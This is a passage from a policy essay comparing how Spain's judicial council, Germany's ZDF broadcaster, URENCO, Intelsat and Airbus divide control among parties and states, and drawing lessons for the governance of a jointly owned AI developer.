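The two parties finally settled in Brussels on 25 June 2024, with a vice-president of the European Commission present at the signing. Their agreement, *Acuerdo para la renovación del CGPJ y la reforma de la LOPJ* (2024), contains a joint list of candidates that both parties promised to vote for. They also promised to support only amendments to the accompanying reform bill that both had signed. El Cronista's *Hubo acuerdo entre socialistas y conservadores y se renueva el poder judicial* reports that each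 side proposed ten of the 20 members. One of the Socialists' ten, Carlos Hugo Preciado, came from their left-wing ally Sumar.

Some of the terms look like a compromise. The bill published by the Congreso de los Diputados requires candidates to appear before a parliamentary committee, gives every member a substitute, and requires a three-fifths vote of the council for its most important appointments. The People's Party also dropped its demand that reform come first, in return for requiring the new council to propose a new way of electing the judicial members. But the parties had committed to the whole list of candidates on the day they signed the agreement, which left little to decide at the hearings.

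*Lottizzazione* would also produce an even split. Xnet, the activist group that wrote the Spanish chapter of Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2025* (2025), blames the blockage on a system that the two main parties control. Vox calls the system quota-sharing, according to La Voz de Galicia's *El Senado aprueba una proposición para que los jueces elijan a doce* (2026). The Socialists instead blame how parties have used the renewal process, and argue that election by parliament gives voters a say in who governs the courts.

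### Twelve votes and thirteen

The new council's reported votes show a persistent split, though one would expect it to be fairly harmonious if the parties had merely divided the benefits. Ten conservatives usually vote against nine progressives. The other two members are Preciado and the president, Isabel Perelló, who also had a progressive reputation when she took office, and both have repeatedly sided with the conservatives.

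That majority of 12 to 9 gave conservatives control of the main committees in October 2025 (infoLibre's *Perelló maniobra con la derecha para lograr el control de puestos clave*). The same majority formed again in July 2026 on judges' workloads (infoLibre's *Perelló vota otra vez con los conservadores del CGPJ*) and on 28 October, when the council renewed its committees (Araque Conde (2026), *Perelló y un vocal de Sumar se vuelven a unir al bloque*). In 2024 the People's Party had claimed that every decision would need a three-fifths majority, so that no group could impose itself on the others (El Cronista's *Tras cinco años y medio de bloqueo el PSOE y el PP*). That claim was too broad, since 12 votes out of 21 are less than three fifths.

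Supreme Court appointments do need three fifths, or 13 votes, and there the arithmetic changes.

| Who votes together | Votes | Enough for ordinary decisions (11)? | Enough for Supreme Court posts (13)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives alone | 10 | No | No |
| Conservatives, Preciado and Perelló | 12 | Yes | No |
| Progressives, Preciado and Perelló | 11 | Yes | No |
| Conservatives and progressives | 19 | Yes | Yes |

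Nine votes are exactly enough to block such an appointment. By early November 2026 the council had six overdue Supreme Court posts to fill and had advertised nine more, according to Libertad Digital's *Los vocales 'sanchistas' del CGPJ bloquean los nombramientos en el Tribunal Supremo* (2026). The right-leaning outlet cites unnamed sources who accuse the nine progressives of following the justice minister's instructions to stall until after the November election. In June, Pascual's *Bloquear para ganar* (2026) had blamed the conservatives instead, reporting in a left-leaning newspaper that they refused to fill one seat in the criminal chamber until three more judges had retired.

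Either bloc can delay appointments, so both accounts may be right. Waiting also makes a trade easier, since two blocs can split four vacancies but not one. Europa Press' *El CGPJ renueva comisiones y Perelló reclama a los vocales acordar nombramientos* reports that Perelló has urged the members to agree on appointments, citing the court's heavy workload.

The parties therefore compromised in the 2024 agreement on who would sit on the council by sharing out the seats. This moved much of the deadlock from parliament into the council. The parties have less control over their nominees than the word "quota" implies, because two nominees from the progressive side now decide many votes against that side. However, contested votes get more press coverage than unanimous ones, so the council may agree more often than these reports suggest.

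The three-fifths rule has also stopped one side from appointing judges alone, as its supporters want. The People's Party strengthened its absolute majority in the Senate on 29 November 2026 and hoped to name four Constitutional Court judges without negotiating with the left, according to Infobae's *El objetivo que se le resiste al PP* (2026). The People's Party and Vox together have 156 senators, five short of the 161 needed. The four judges due to be replaced finished their terms in December 2025 but remain in office. They include the court's president, whom the People's Party accuses of favouring the Socialists.

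Three days after the election, Libertad Digital's *El PP estudia un pacto exprés con el PSOE aprovechando su "debilidad"* (2026) reported, again from unnamed sources, that the People's Party was considering a quick deal with the PSOE in which each party would name two judges. Two of the outgoing judges are progressives and two are conservatives, so the deal would not change the court's balance. The rule would have prevented one party from taking all four seats by encouraging two parties to split them.

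The People's Party wants judges to elect the council's twelve judicial members again. The Senate backed such a bill in June 2026, and the Socialists opposed it. The bill would reduce the number of seats the parties fill from 20 to eight, which is closer to the remedy Germany's Constitutional Court imposed on a broadcaster.

### Too many politicians at ZDF

ZDF is a national television broadcaster that Germany's 16 states run under a treaty. Its Television Council sets programme guidelines and elects the director general, and a smaller Administrative Council supervises management and the budget. The Local's *Court* (2014) traces the court case to a contract dispute in 2009. The director general wanted to keep Nikolaus Brender as editor-in-chief, but a conservative state premier on the Administrative Council campaigned against him. Under a three-fifths rule, Brender needed nine of the council's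 14 votes, and he got seven. The rule made political interference easier in this case, because his opponents could remove him without a majority.

In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014), the Federal Constitutional Court counted how many members were part of the state or close to it, based on whether they held political power or competed for it. This included ministers, members of parliament, mayors and delegates of political parties, although parties are not state bodies. The court left out judges and university representatives because they do not normally compete for office.

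By this test, 34 of the Television Council's 77 members were state-linked: 16 from the states, three from the federal government, 12 from parties and three from local government. So were six of the Administrative Council's 14 members. Neither group had a majority, but each was large enough to block decisions that needed a three-fifths vote. The court limited state-linked members to one third of each council, so that there would be at least two other members for every state-linked one. The same limit applies to the councils' committees, where much of the real decision-making takes place.

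The court reasoned that public television should reflect the range of views in society, and that the people who supervise it should come from many parts of society. These supervisors should act as "advocates of the interest of the general public" rather than lobby for the groups that sent them. Politicians may take part because theirs is one perspective among others, but they may not dominate, since they have an interest in using the broadcaster to gain or keep power. The court also worried that the largest association in each field would always get the seat, and told legislators to make room for smaller and newer groups.

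A cap on politicians would achieve little if politicians chose the other members. State premiers had directly picked 16 members who were supposed to represent areas of society such as culture and science. The court ended that practice and barred holders of senior party posts from the seats reserved for outsiders. It also required that members be dismissed only for important reasons and that the public be able to learn what the councils discuss.

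### The rebuilt councils and the "circles of friends"

The state premiers, whose influence the court had limited, negotiated the new treaty themselves. *Public Media in Germany* (Moritz, 2015) reports that they cut the Television Council to 60 members and its political seats from 34 to 20. They also cut the Administrative Council to 12 members, four of them from the states. Politicians could no longer block decisions on either council.

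| Body | Members | State-linked members | Votes needed to block a three-fifths decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television Council, before | 77 | 34 | 31 |
| Television Council, after | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| Administrative Council, before | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Administrative Council, after | 12 | 4 | 5 |

These figures are based on the assumption that outsiders act independently of the parties. Before the ruling, all but one of the Television Council's members belonged to one of two "circles of friends", informal groups that leaned left or right and settled most questions before the official meetings. Justice Andreas Paulus, who dissented from part of the judgment, said that a member who joined neither circle gave up any influence. He argued that associations depend too much on politicians to stand up to them as equals.

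Paulus wanted to keep members of governments off the Administrative Council entirely and predicted that the circles would survive a one-third cap. The majority accepted that they might, but expected them to follow party lines less automatically once most members came from outside politics. Leonhard Dobusch, who joined the new Television Council in 2016 in a seat for internet matters, has described the circles as still meeting before its sessions. His account supports Paulus's prediction but does not show how far the parties still direct the circles. Durante and Knight measured politicians' speaking time on RAI, and researchers could compare the same measure at ZDF before and after 2016 to see whether its news changed.

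### Party agreement or a party cap

The two cases show how each rule can fail, but they cannot show which works better, because Spain and Germany differ in much more than these rules. German parties routinely govern in coalitions, while Spain's two largest parties seldom share power. A judicial council also does different work from a broadcaster's council.

Suppose an AI developer has a nine-member board that needs six votes for major decisions. If the governing party names five members and the opposition names four, either side can block a decision. The two parties may then deadlock, as parties did in Spain, or divide the senior posts between them.

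Suppose the parties name only three members, two from the government and one from the opposition, and the other six come from outside politics. The three cannot pass or block anything, even together. But if the six outsiders join party circles, three on each side, the board again has blocs of five and four and would decide as it did without the cap.

Requiring parties to agree on appointments protects better than a cap on politicians when the main danger is one party taking over. It does little to stop parties from colluding, which a cap makes harder by giving most votes to people outside the deal. The two rules can also be combined. The German court accepted three-fifths votes at ZDF and even regarded them as a safeguard for diversity when the Television Council elects members of the Administrative Council. It objected only to a membership that gave politicians enough seats to block those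 votes.

The case for a cap on politicians is strongest when a developer decides how its model answers questions about the government, since a state-owned model that millions of people consult resembles a public broadcaster. The case is weaker for decisions about military access to the model, because elected officials are responsible for defence and members chosen by universities or charities would have less claim to overrule them. A developer could put a mostly non-party council in charge of the rules its model follows and require cross-party consent to appoint the heads of security and research.

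Whoever selects the outsiders could still capture the board. Drafters could rotate the nominating organisations, exclude anyone who recently held party office, and draw the final names by lot from a list of qualified candidates. They would have less freedom in designing a US federal board, because under *Buckley v. Valeo* universities and professional bodies could not appoint its members.

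## URENCO and Intelsat, companies governed by treaty

When parties in one country share control of a public body, a later parliament can rewrite the rules. But states that own a company together can fix their consent rights in a treaty, which none of them can amend alone. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany did this for URENCO, a company that enriches uranium. A larger group of states did it for Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill uses as his model for an international AI project.

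Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, while nuclear weapons typically use about 90%. URENCO raises the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and the same machines can produce material for a bomb. Its owners therefore had to let the company sell fuel while preventing the technology from spreading.

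### A board for the business, a committee for the technology

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. The treaty entitles each state, or companies it nominates, to an equal interest in the joint business (UK government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). The British and Dutch governments each own a third of URENCO through holding companies, according to Urenco's *Governance*. The German utilities RWE and E.ON share the remaining third.

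URENCO's board sets strategy and answers to the shareholders. A separate Joint Committee supervises the technology on behalf of the three governments. Each government has one representative with one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee can issue directives that the company must carry out, but URENCO says the committee has no role in day-to-day operations. Germany's government can therefore block any committee decision even though it owns no shares.

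| Matter | Who decides | Default outcome without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries | Joint Committee | No export |
| Transferring or licensing centrifuge know-how outside them | Joint Committee | The know-how stays |
| Changing the make-up of the company | Joint Committee | The present structure stays |
| Choosing the site of a major plant | The company proposes, the Joint Committee approves | No plant there |
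| Filling orders from customers in the three countries | The company | The company must do its best to fill them |

The defaults in the first four rows follow from the need for approval. The rule in the last row keeps a government from using its veto to cut off a partner's fuel, though it can still veto sales abroad. If URENCO lacks the capacity to fill a domestic order, the customer's country can require it to expand by paying whatever part of the cost the company and the other governments will not.

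Under the treaty, the committee also had to approve any clauses with major financial implications in the main contracts between the joint enterprises until URENCO had built its first 350 tonnes of annual capacity. The founders of an AI developer could require similar approval while it builds its first data centres, when a few contracts commit most of the money.

Any government has been able to leave with a year's notice since the treaty's tenth year. The limits on weapons use, the safeguards and the secrecy rules stay in force until the governments agree on replacements, so a departing state cannot immediately use or share what it learned without restriction.

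The owners later separated the centrifuge technology from the enrichment plants. The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which URENCO and the French company Orano own equally, now designs and builds the centrifuges. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the plants as "black boxes" because the firms that run them do not have access to the technology inside, with a few exceptions such as information for safety regulators. France joined the three governments in supervising ETC under the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005.

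### What Khan took from Almelo

The unanimity rule did not prevent the worst known security breach in URENCO's history. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. In 1974 he helped translate German centrifuge documents at Almelo, and at the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers. Hibbs and Rengifo trace secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran to the technology he stole.

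Divided control failed to prevent the theft because Khan did not need anyone's vote to steal the designs. The treaty already required common security procedures, but an employee with access could bypass all three governments. The partnership may even have made the theft easier, since it brought German designs to a Dutch site where Khan could read them. A project with one owner can also leak, as the Manhattan Project did to Soviet spies, but each partner that receives a copy of a secret adds another place to steal it from.

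The governments improved their security afterwards. Hibbs and Rengifo report that since at least the mid-1990s the governments have shared a data-protection system, supported by their police and counter-intelligence agencies. An AI developer owned by several states would likewise need common rules on who may handle the weights, backed by inspections at every site, even if each state had a vote on exports.

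### Fuel for Brazil

A 1975 deal with Brazil tested the veto. West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with technology for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from used fuel. URENCO was to supply enriched uranium for the first of the reactors. Brazil was under military rule and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

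Many members of the Dutch parliament feared that Brazil would extract plutonium from the fuel and use it in a bomb. They wanted stronger guarantees about how the plutonium would be stored, while the German and British governments wanted the sale to proceed. Exports needed a unanimous vote, so the Dutch government could hold up the contract, but it consented in 1978 after the partners had sought further assurances from Brazil.

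In this case divided control delayed a decision and brought more scrutiny of its terms, but did not stop the sale. One reason may be that the Netherlands also stood to gain from URENCO's growth, and its partners could threaten to build new capacity elsewhere. A party whose consent is required may find it hard to refuse for long if it depends on the company's success.

The veto also didn't cover what was arguably the more dangerous part of the deal, West Germany's sale to Brazil of a different enrichment method that forced uranium gas through curved nozzles. The Dutch had no vote on that sale because the Treaty of Almelo covered only centrifuges. The nozzle method never became commercially viable, and Brazil's navy secretly developed centrifuges instead. An AI treaty that covered only one company's models would have the same gap if a member could help a foreign customer train its own models.

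### The sale that did not happen

By 2013 all three shareholder groups were willing to sell. Britain wanted to reduce its national debt, and the German utilities had been trying to leave for over a decade. Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power made them more determined to do so. The Dutch government had preferred to keep the existing structure, but agreed to sell in May 2013, partly because buyers would pay more for the whole company than for a minority stake.

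According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the Dutch set conditions for the sale. They wanted the three governments to be able to approve shareholders and the size of their holdings, veto later share sales, and take away a shareholder's votes. The governments would also oversee new enrichment contracts and could dismiss directors who endangered security, safety or supply. Representatives of the other sellers and potential buyers replied that nobody would want the company on those terms.

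The objection is understandable, since a government could cancel the votes of shares an investor had paid for. But without such rights, the governments would have had to rely on the treaty to restrain an owner they did not know. Hibbs and Rengifo thought the treaty would be enough, because the Joint Committee would still control exports and new owners would not gain access to centrifuge designs. They wanted the governments to reaffirm their duties but leave routine business to the shareholders.

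The owners kept their shares, and S&P Global Ratings' *Urenco Ltd* (2026) lists the same three equal holdings in June 2026. The unanimity requirement strengthened the Dutch position and made the existing ownership the default, but it was probably not the only obstacle to a sale. Demand for enrichment weakened after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which made the company harder to sell at the price its owners wanted.

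Divided control therefore helped those who wanted to keep foreign buyers out of URENCO, but it made it harder for the utilities to sell their stakes. Käckenhoff and Hansen (2026), in *Medien*, report that RWE has repeatedly said it would like to sell, and that E.ON's chief executive has said E.ON can consider a sale only with the German government's consent. A state that invites private investors into an AI developer could face the same trade-off. The more consent rights it keeps, the less investors will pay for their shares and the harder it will be for them to sell.

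The German government may now buy the utilities out. In November 2026, its draft budget for 2027 gained a €4 billion item for stakes in energy companies. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Berichte* (2026) confirmed through parliamentary sources that the government was planning to take the German third of URENCO, though the ministries and companies would not comment. If that third cost €4 billion, the whole company would be worth €12 billion. The Bundestag has since passed the budget, but by early December there was no confirmation that the item was still in it or of what it would pay for.

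Germany's reported motives concern control more than profit. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that American interest in buying into URENCO prompted the German government to act quickly. *Gjermania planifikon të blejë aksionet e RWE dhe E.ON në Urenco*, relaying a Reuters report, says the purchase would not be final before mid-2027. If it goes through, all three governments will own shares in the company whose exports they supervise.

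### Britain's submarine fuel

Britain has found a weak point in the treaty. On 29 June 2026 URENCO announced that the British government had asked it to help restore domestic production of reactor fuel for defence. British nuclear submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, which Britain stopped producing in 1962 and has since obtained from the United States.

The Treaty of Almelo bars URENCO from producing weapon-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but it does not mention submarine fuel. The treaty's ban on enrichment outside the partnership covers only commercial use. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) concludes that Britain could legally build a separate military plant. The Joint Committee has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member or attach conditions to their supply, because its control over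 transfers applies to countries outside the partnership.

Mareike Hermeier, a Left party member of the Bundestag, argues that the treaty's unanimity principle amounts to a German veto, as taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer* reports. She would be right if Britain's plan required a decision assigned to the committee. The panel's narrower reading fits the treaty's text better for a separate plant on British soil. Germany could dispute that interpretation, but the treaty lets another government block arbitration on security grounds, and Britain would have an obvious reason to do so.

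The partners could still use ETC to stop the supply of centrifuges. Since URENCO and Orano own it equally, the Dutch, German or French side could instruct its representatives to vote no. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that this would technically be an internal company matter, and that it is unclear how much of it the public would see. Governments could therefore settle a question of military policy through a corporate vote and deny having influenced it.

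The Dutch government told parliament that when the partners founded URENCO, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for defence, and that the company was obliged to cooperate. It added that the British plan "contributes to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies" but that further details had to stay secret.

Germany was slower to comment. In July, a junior minister wrote in reply to a question from the Left party that the plan complied with the NPT and the Treaty of Almelo, according to Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*. She added that Britain did not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany. But neither she nor URENCO would tell taz whether the company's research arm in the German town of Gronau would contribute.

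The International Panel on Fissile Materials suggests that Germany faced less pressure to speak because two utilities, not the state, own the German shares. That reason would no longer apply if the state bought them. But the purchase might make the German government less willing to object, since Dagens PS, again citing Handelsblatt, reports that Germany planned it at Britain's request.

The founders of a joint AI developer would need to decide whether their consent rights also cover members' own use of its models. A treaty could require unanimity before outsiders use a model but let each member use its own copy for defence. That would do little to stop a member's leader from misusing the model at home.

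### Intelsat's largest member

Equal votes were possible at URENCO because its three founders had comparable programmes. At Intelsat, the United States was far ahead of the other members in satellite technology. It wanted a global system quickly, partly to win prestige in the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries to build one. Shareholders elected 12 of its 15 directors, six of whom represented telephone and telegraph companies, and the President appointed the other three.

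In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Members invested in the satellites and received votes based on their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The estimates included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, which increased the American share.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the United States' share of the votes in Intelsat at 60.1% at the start and at least 50.5% later. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. A 60.1% share could therefore have fallen to 49.9%, short of the majority the United States wanted to be sure of keeping. The opening figure was probably 61%, which would have fallen only to 50.6%.

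The United States' majority guaranteed it a veto but did not let it decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, 8.5 extra points were enough for some decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, so the United States could proceed without Europe if Canada, Japan and Australia all supported it.

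Unlike the falling threshold in the Italian bill on RAI, this rule never let the largest member decide alone. By waiting, the United States could change whose consent it needed, but it still needed the consent of at least one other member.

Europe's position weakened as more members joined. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they and the three non-European allies together had the 12.5 points the United States needed, assuming the requirement stayed the same. With their support, the United States could pass any important decision without a European vote. This could happen without an amendment to the voting rule, so drafters who expect new members should recalculate who can block decisions as each one joins.

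Forethought reports that members took most decisions unanimously. This may mean that the supermajority rule encouraged compromise, or that members saw little point in opposing the United States, which had so much of the technology. The United States, the largest member, also had influence beyond its votes. Its company, COMSAT, both represented it and managed the satellite system, so the other members often voted on plans that COMSAT had prepared.

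Intelsat's founders limited one kind of shared capture, in which members divide contracts among their own companies regardless of merit. Members were supposed to receive contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their firms matched competitors on price and quality. A state-owned AI developer could set the same condition for data-centre contracts.

### How the American share fell

The other members had accepted the interim terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. They expected their bargaining position to improve as their own technology advanced. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979.

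The new agreements also gave the Board of Governors, which supervised the business, two ways to pass an important decision. At least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes could approve it, or all but three of the governors could, however few votes they held.

| | Interim rules, 1964 | Definitive rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | About 61%, with a floor of 50.5% | At most 40% |
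| Votes the US needed from others for important decisions | 12.5 points, or 8.5 after 60 days for some | At least 26.7 points and three governors, under the two-thirds rule |
| Could the US block such a decision alone? | Yes | No |

At the 40% cap, the United States could still block a proposal under the two-thirds rule. But the proposal could pass by the alternative route if nearly all the other governors wanted it, so the United States needed three allies to veto it. This arrangement protected smaller members from domination and prevented the largest member from obstructing the organisation alone. MacAskill's plan, which gives the United States a majority, is closer to the interim rules than to those that replaced them.

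Intelsat's record suggests that supermajority requirements need not stall a technical project. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered all the inhabited continents by 1969. But its members broadly agreed on the goal, and American technology was available from the start, so the case is weaker evidence of what happens when members disagree over whether a system is safe to build.

In 2001 the member states turned Intelsat into a private company. It had lost business to national and regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required the same low prices in poorer ones. The United States also had less reason to subsidise its influence abroad after the Cold War ended. The voting system had not broken down, but the main owners no longer had much use for it.

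### Uranium, satellites and AI models

An AI treaty would have to cover a much wider range of uses than the URENCO or Intelsat treaties. Inspectors can measure how far URENCO has enriched a sample of uranium, and a member can object to exporting it to a particular country. People may use a single AI model to help a hospital, design a weapon and draft propaganda, and its owners may not know in advance what it can do. Even though URENCO's product is narrow, its treaty's ban on weapons did not cover submarine fuel. Consent rights over who may use a model, and with what safeguards, would probably work better than a list of forbidden purposes.

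AI developers may also need faster decisions than these treaty arrangements allow. A government that plans new commercial research on centrifuges must first offer the work to the joint company, which has four months to accept. Dutch lawmakers debated the Treaty of Cardiff for two years before ratifying it. Such delays are tolerable when an enrichment plant takes years to build and then runs for decades. But an AI developer may need to withdraw a dangerous model within hours, so even Intelsat's 60 days would be far too long.

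Unanimity would still suit slow decisions such as admitting a member, selling the company or moving model weights to a new country. For faster ones, the governments could agree on conditions in advance and let the company act within them. Any member could order a short pause if it thought the company had broken them. This would preserve URENCO's separation of business from security, but the conditions would need constant revision as models improved.

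Intelsat's promise to renegotiate relied on the weaker members gaining bargaining power over time. Forethought notes that a growing American lead in AI would make the United States less willing to give up influence later. At Intelsat, the United States used its early majority to choose a satellite design that suited its interests. The first rules written for an AI model could matter just as much, so allies would be wise to insist on strong consent rights from the beginning.

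They may have the leverage to do so. Other countries could not have built Intelsat's satellites, but they could influence the company because a global network needed their radio frequencies and ground stations. AI developers depend on advanced chips made in Taiwanese factories with Dutch machines. Forethought argues that this gives American allies more leverage than they had in 1964. That leverage would shrink if the United States built its own supply chain or already had enough chips.

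URENCO's control of physical equipment is the hardest thing to carry over to AI. Even with Khan's designs, Pakistan needed years to buy specialised parts, build thousands of centrifuges and get them to work, which gave other governments some chance to notice. A thief who copies a model's weights faces no such delay. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they cannot prove that nobody has made another copy of a file.

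URENCO's black boxes offer a partial answer, because they let a plant's operators use centrifuges without learning how to make them. An AI developer could similarly let members send questions to a model without receiving its weights. That would leave fewer copies to steal but would let whoever hosts the model cut the others off. URENCO's founders reduced that danger by giving each country its own plant and obliging the company to try to fill domestic orders. A joint AI developer would have to guarantee access another way, or give members their own copies and accept a greater risk of theft.

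## Airbus, from a government pact to limited state rights

URENCO's governments must still agree unanimously on decisions about its technology. The founders of Airbus's parent company also began with mutual vetoes, but gave up most of them in 2013. Airbus is a rare case of state shareholders agreeing to have less power over a company's managers.

Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium. The French partner built the cockpit, the German partner the fuselage, the British partner the wings and the Spanish partner the tail. In July 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), which later took the Airbus name. BAE Systems, the British partner, kept a 20% stake in Airbus until 2006.

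### Two chairmen and two chief executives

EADS's *Reference Document Financial Year 2000* (2001) sets out how the founders shared power. The German carmaker DaimlerChrysler and a French holding company, Sogeade, each held 30.29% of the shares, and Spain's state holding company held 5.53%. The three pooled their votes, which gave them about two thirds of the total. The French state owned half of Sogeade, and private investors led by the Lagardère media group owned the other half. The German government owned no shares and relied on DaimlerChrysler to look after its interests.

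EADS had eleven directors. DaimlerChrysler and Sogeade each nominated five, including one independent, and Spain nominated one. The board needed seven votes to act, so the five directors from either side could block any decision, and neither side could pass one with only the Spanish director's support.

Each side also supplied a chairman and a chief executive. If the chief executives disagreed, the question went to the chairmen. If the board deadlocked, the question usually went to Jean-Luc Lagardère and the head of DaimlerChrysler. Each of these steps paired one person from each side, so it could end in another tie. The one real tie-breaker was a shareholders' meeting at which the founding blocks had no votes, but it could only take questions that shareholders could legally decide. An AI developer could copy this by sending deadlocked decisions to a body on which the deadlocked parties have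 no vote.

The French state had a further veto inside Sogeade over acquisitions and sales worth more than €500 million, strategic alliances, some large share issues and the ballistic missile business. If the state's nominees at Sogeade voted against a proposal on any of these matters, Sogeade's directors at EADS had to do the same.

If one of these vetoes caused a deadlock, DaimlerChrysler could force the French side to buy its entire EADS stake at an average market price, unless the French state had refused a decision about missiles. At the €18 a share that investors paid in the 2000 flotation, the stake would have cost about €4.8 billion. The prospect of this purchase gave the French state a reason not to use its vetoes as bargaining chips, though it might also have discouraged justified refusals.

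### The A380 and the contest for the top job

In June 2006 EADS announced new delays to the A380, its double-deck airliner, and its share price fell 26% in a day. The original schedule called for 80 aircraft to be delivered by the end of 2008, but by October 2006 that figure had been cut to 14. According to DW's *Overruns Force Re-Think*, EADS expected the latest setback to reduce its operating profit by €2.8 billion over five years.

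The immediate cause was wiring. In a French Senate inquiry, *Rapport d'information sur la situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution*, Le Grand and Ries (2007) explain that engineers in Hamburg had not mastered the software for a three-dimensional model of the aircraft and could not keep up with frequent design changes. The parts did not fit together at final assembly in Toulouse. Each aircraft had about 530 kilometres of wiring, which workers had to redo by hand on the early ones.

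Time (2006) blamed the company's structure, in which "horse-trading trumps industrial efficiency". Le Grand and Ries partly agree. They found that political and territorial bargaining shaped the division of work among Airbus's sites, and that divided leadership made the errors harder to catch. But they point out that EADS's other programmes had no comparable trouble under the same leadership structure. The pact probably made a technical failure worse, but the evidence does not show that it caused the failure.

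The testimony about political influence on the choice of leaders is more direct. Arnaud Lagardère, by then the French co-chairman, told the senators that Airbus's head, Noël Forgeard, had neglected the A380 while lobbying ministries to make him EADS's French chief executive. He also said that the economy minister, Francis Mer, had used his influence on Forgeard's behalf. Lagardère had an interest in blaming others because he shared responsibility for the company. But the senators accepted that rivalry at the top had contributed substantially to the delay, and they criticised political appointments.

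Both Forgeard and the man he wanted to replace, Philippe Camus, were French. The pact stopped the French side from taking the German side's post, but it did not prevent a contest for the French one. The state had no directors of its own on the EADS board and, according to the senators, at most a veto over Lagardère's nominees. If Lagardère's account is right, the minister's support for Forgeard was a form of influence that the state could deny.

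Forgeard and Gustav Humbert, Airbus's German head, resigned in July 2006, largely because of pressure from investors, especially DaimlerChrysler and Lagardère, according to FlightGlobal. Christian Streiff, a Frenchman, took over Airbus and reported to Tom Enders, EADS's German chief executive. Airbus's head had to report to the EADS chief executive of the other nationality, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable (Scoop's *Cablegate*). Streiff left in October. DW's *Musical Chairs* cites press reports that the board had refused him the autonomy he wanted, which is plausible but less well documented than the reporting rule.

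In July 2007 the shareholders moved to a single German chairman and a single French chief executive. EADS's *Changes in management and leadership structure* (2007) says the board would decide most matters by simple majority and the chief executive could approve investments below €350 million alone. Both national sides still had to agree on the top three leaders and on major strategic decisions. EADS also consulted the German government, and the leaked cable reports that the German chancellor and the French president had to be involved in ending the old system.

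### The merger that Berlin opposed

EADS and BAE Systems, by then mainly a defence company, tried to merge in 2012 but abandoned the attempt on 10 October. In a joint statement quoted by the Associated Press (2012), they blamed the conflicting interests of their "government stakeholders" without naming a country.

Other accounts point to Germany. BAE's chief executive, Ian King, agreed when a reporter asked whether Berlin had caused more problems than Paris (Blamont, Rinke and Sassard, *EADS, BAE call off world's biggest arms merger*, 2012). Enders told employees he had never expected such opposition, "in particular not in Berlin" (The Local, *EADS boss surprised by German reaction to talks*, 2012). Germany's defence minister denied that his country was to blame.

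One dispute was over the size of the state shareholdings. France wanted to be able to raise its stake to 13.5%, and Germany insisted on the right to match it. Britain wanted a limit of 10% each because it feared that France and Germany together could approach a blocking minority. If important resolutions needed two thirds of the votes cast and three quarters of the shares voted, two stakes of 13.5% would make up 36% of the votes, enough to block. Two stakes of 10% would make up only 27%. BAE also had a commercial reason to worry, because nearly half its revenue came from the American armed forces and Washington was wary of suppliers under foreign government influence.

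German officials told Blamont and colleagues that they had doubted the commercial case for the EADS-BAE merger. Agence Europe's *Commission refuses to comment on failed EADS BAE merger* also cites fears about jobs before an election, a loss of German influence and the cost of buying a stake. IndustryWeek's *Failed EADS-BAE Merger* reports that Germany wanted the headquarters, and that EADS executives said Germany never explained its refusal.

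The German government had no direct stake in EADS, and the companies ended the talks before any shareholder vote, so the government's opposition left no formal decision that anyone could examine or challenge. The opposition may still have been right, since BAE's largest shareholder was also unconvinced by the deal, and EADS's share price rose more than 5% on the day the talks collapsed.

### What the states gave up and kept

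Eight weeks later, EADS and its main shareholders agreed to end the founding pact. Leftly's *The failed EADS and BAE merger and how Merkel's wings were clipped* presents this as Enders's victory over Chancellor Angela Merkel. The failed merger may have hastened the agreement, but it was not the only cause. The French senators had called for similar changes in 2007, and Lagardère and Daimler (formerly DaimlerChrysler) wanted to reduce their holdings.

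Under the terms announced by EADS (2012), France and Germany would hold about 12% each and Spain about 4%. Germany was acquiring its first direct stake. France had to give up votes, and DW's *New EADS shareholdings* (2012) reports that it would place its extra 3% in a Dutch foundation that could not vote. No shareholder, alone or in a group, could hold more than 15%, though the three states needed an exception for their combined 28%. Shareholders approved the new rules in March 2013.

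| Decision | Pact of 2000 | Changes of 2007 | Rules of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary board business | Both national sides | Simple majority | No group of directors has a veto |
| Choosing the top leaders | Each side names a chairman and a chief executive | Both sides approve one of each | The board, without state approval |
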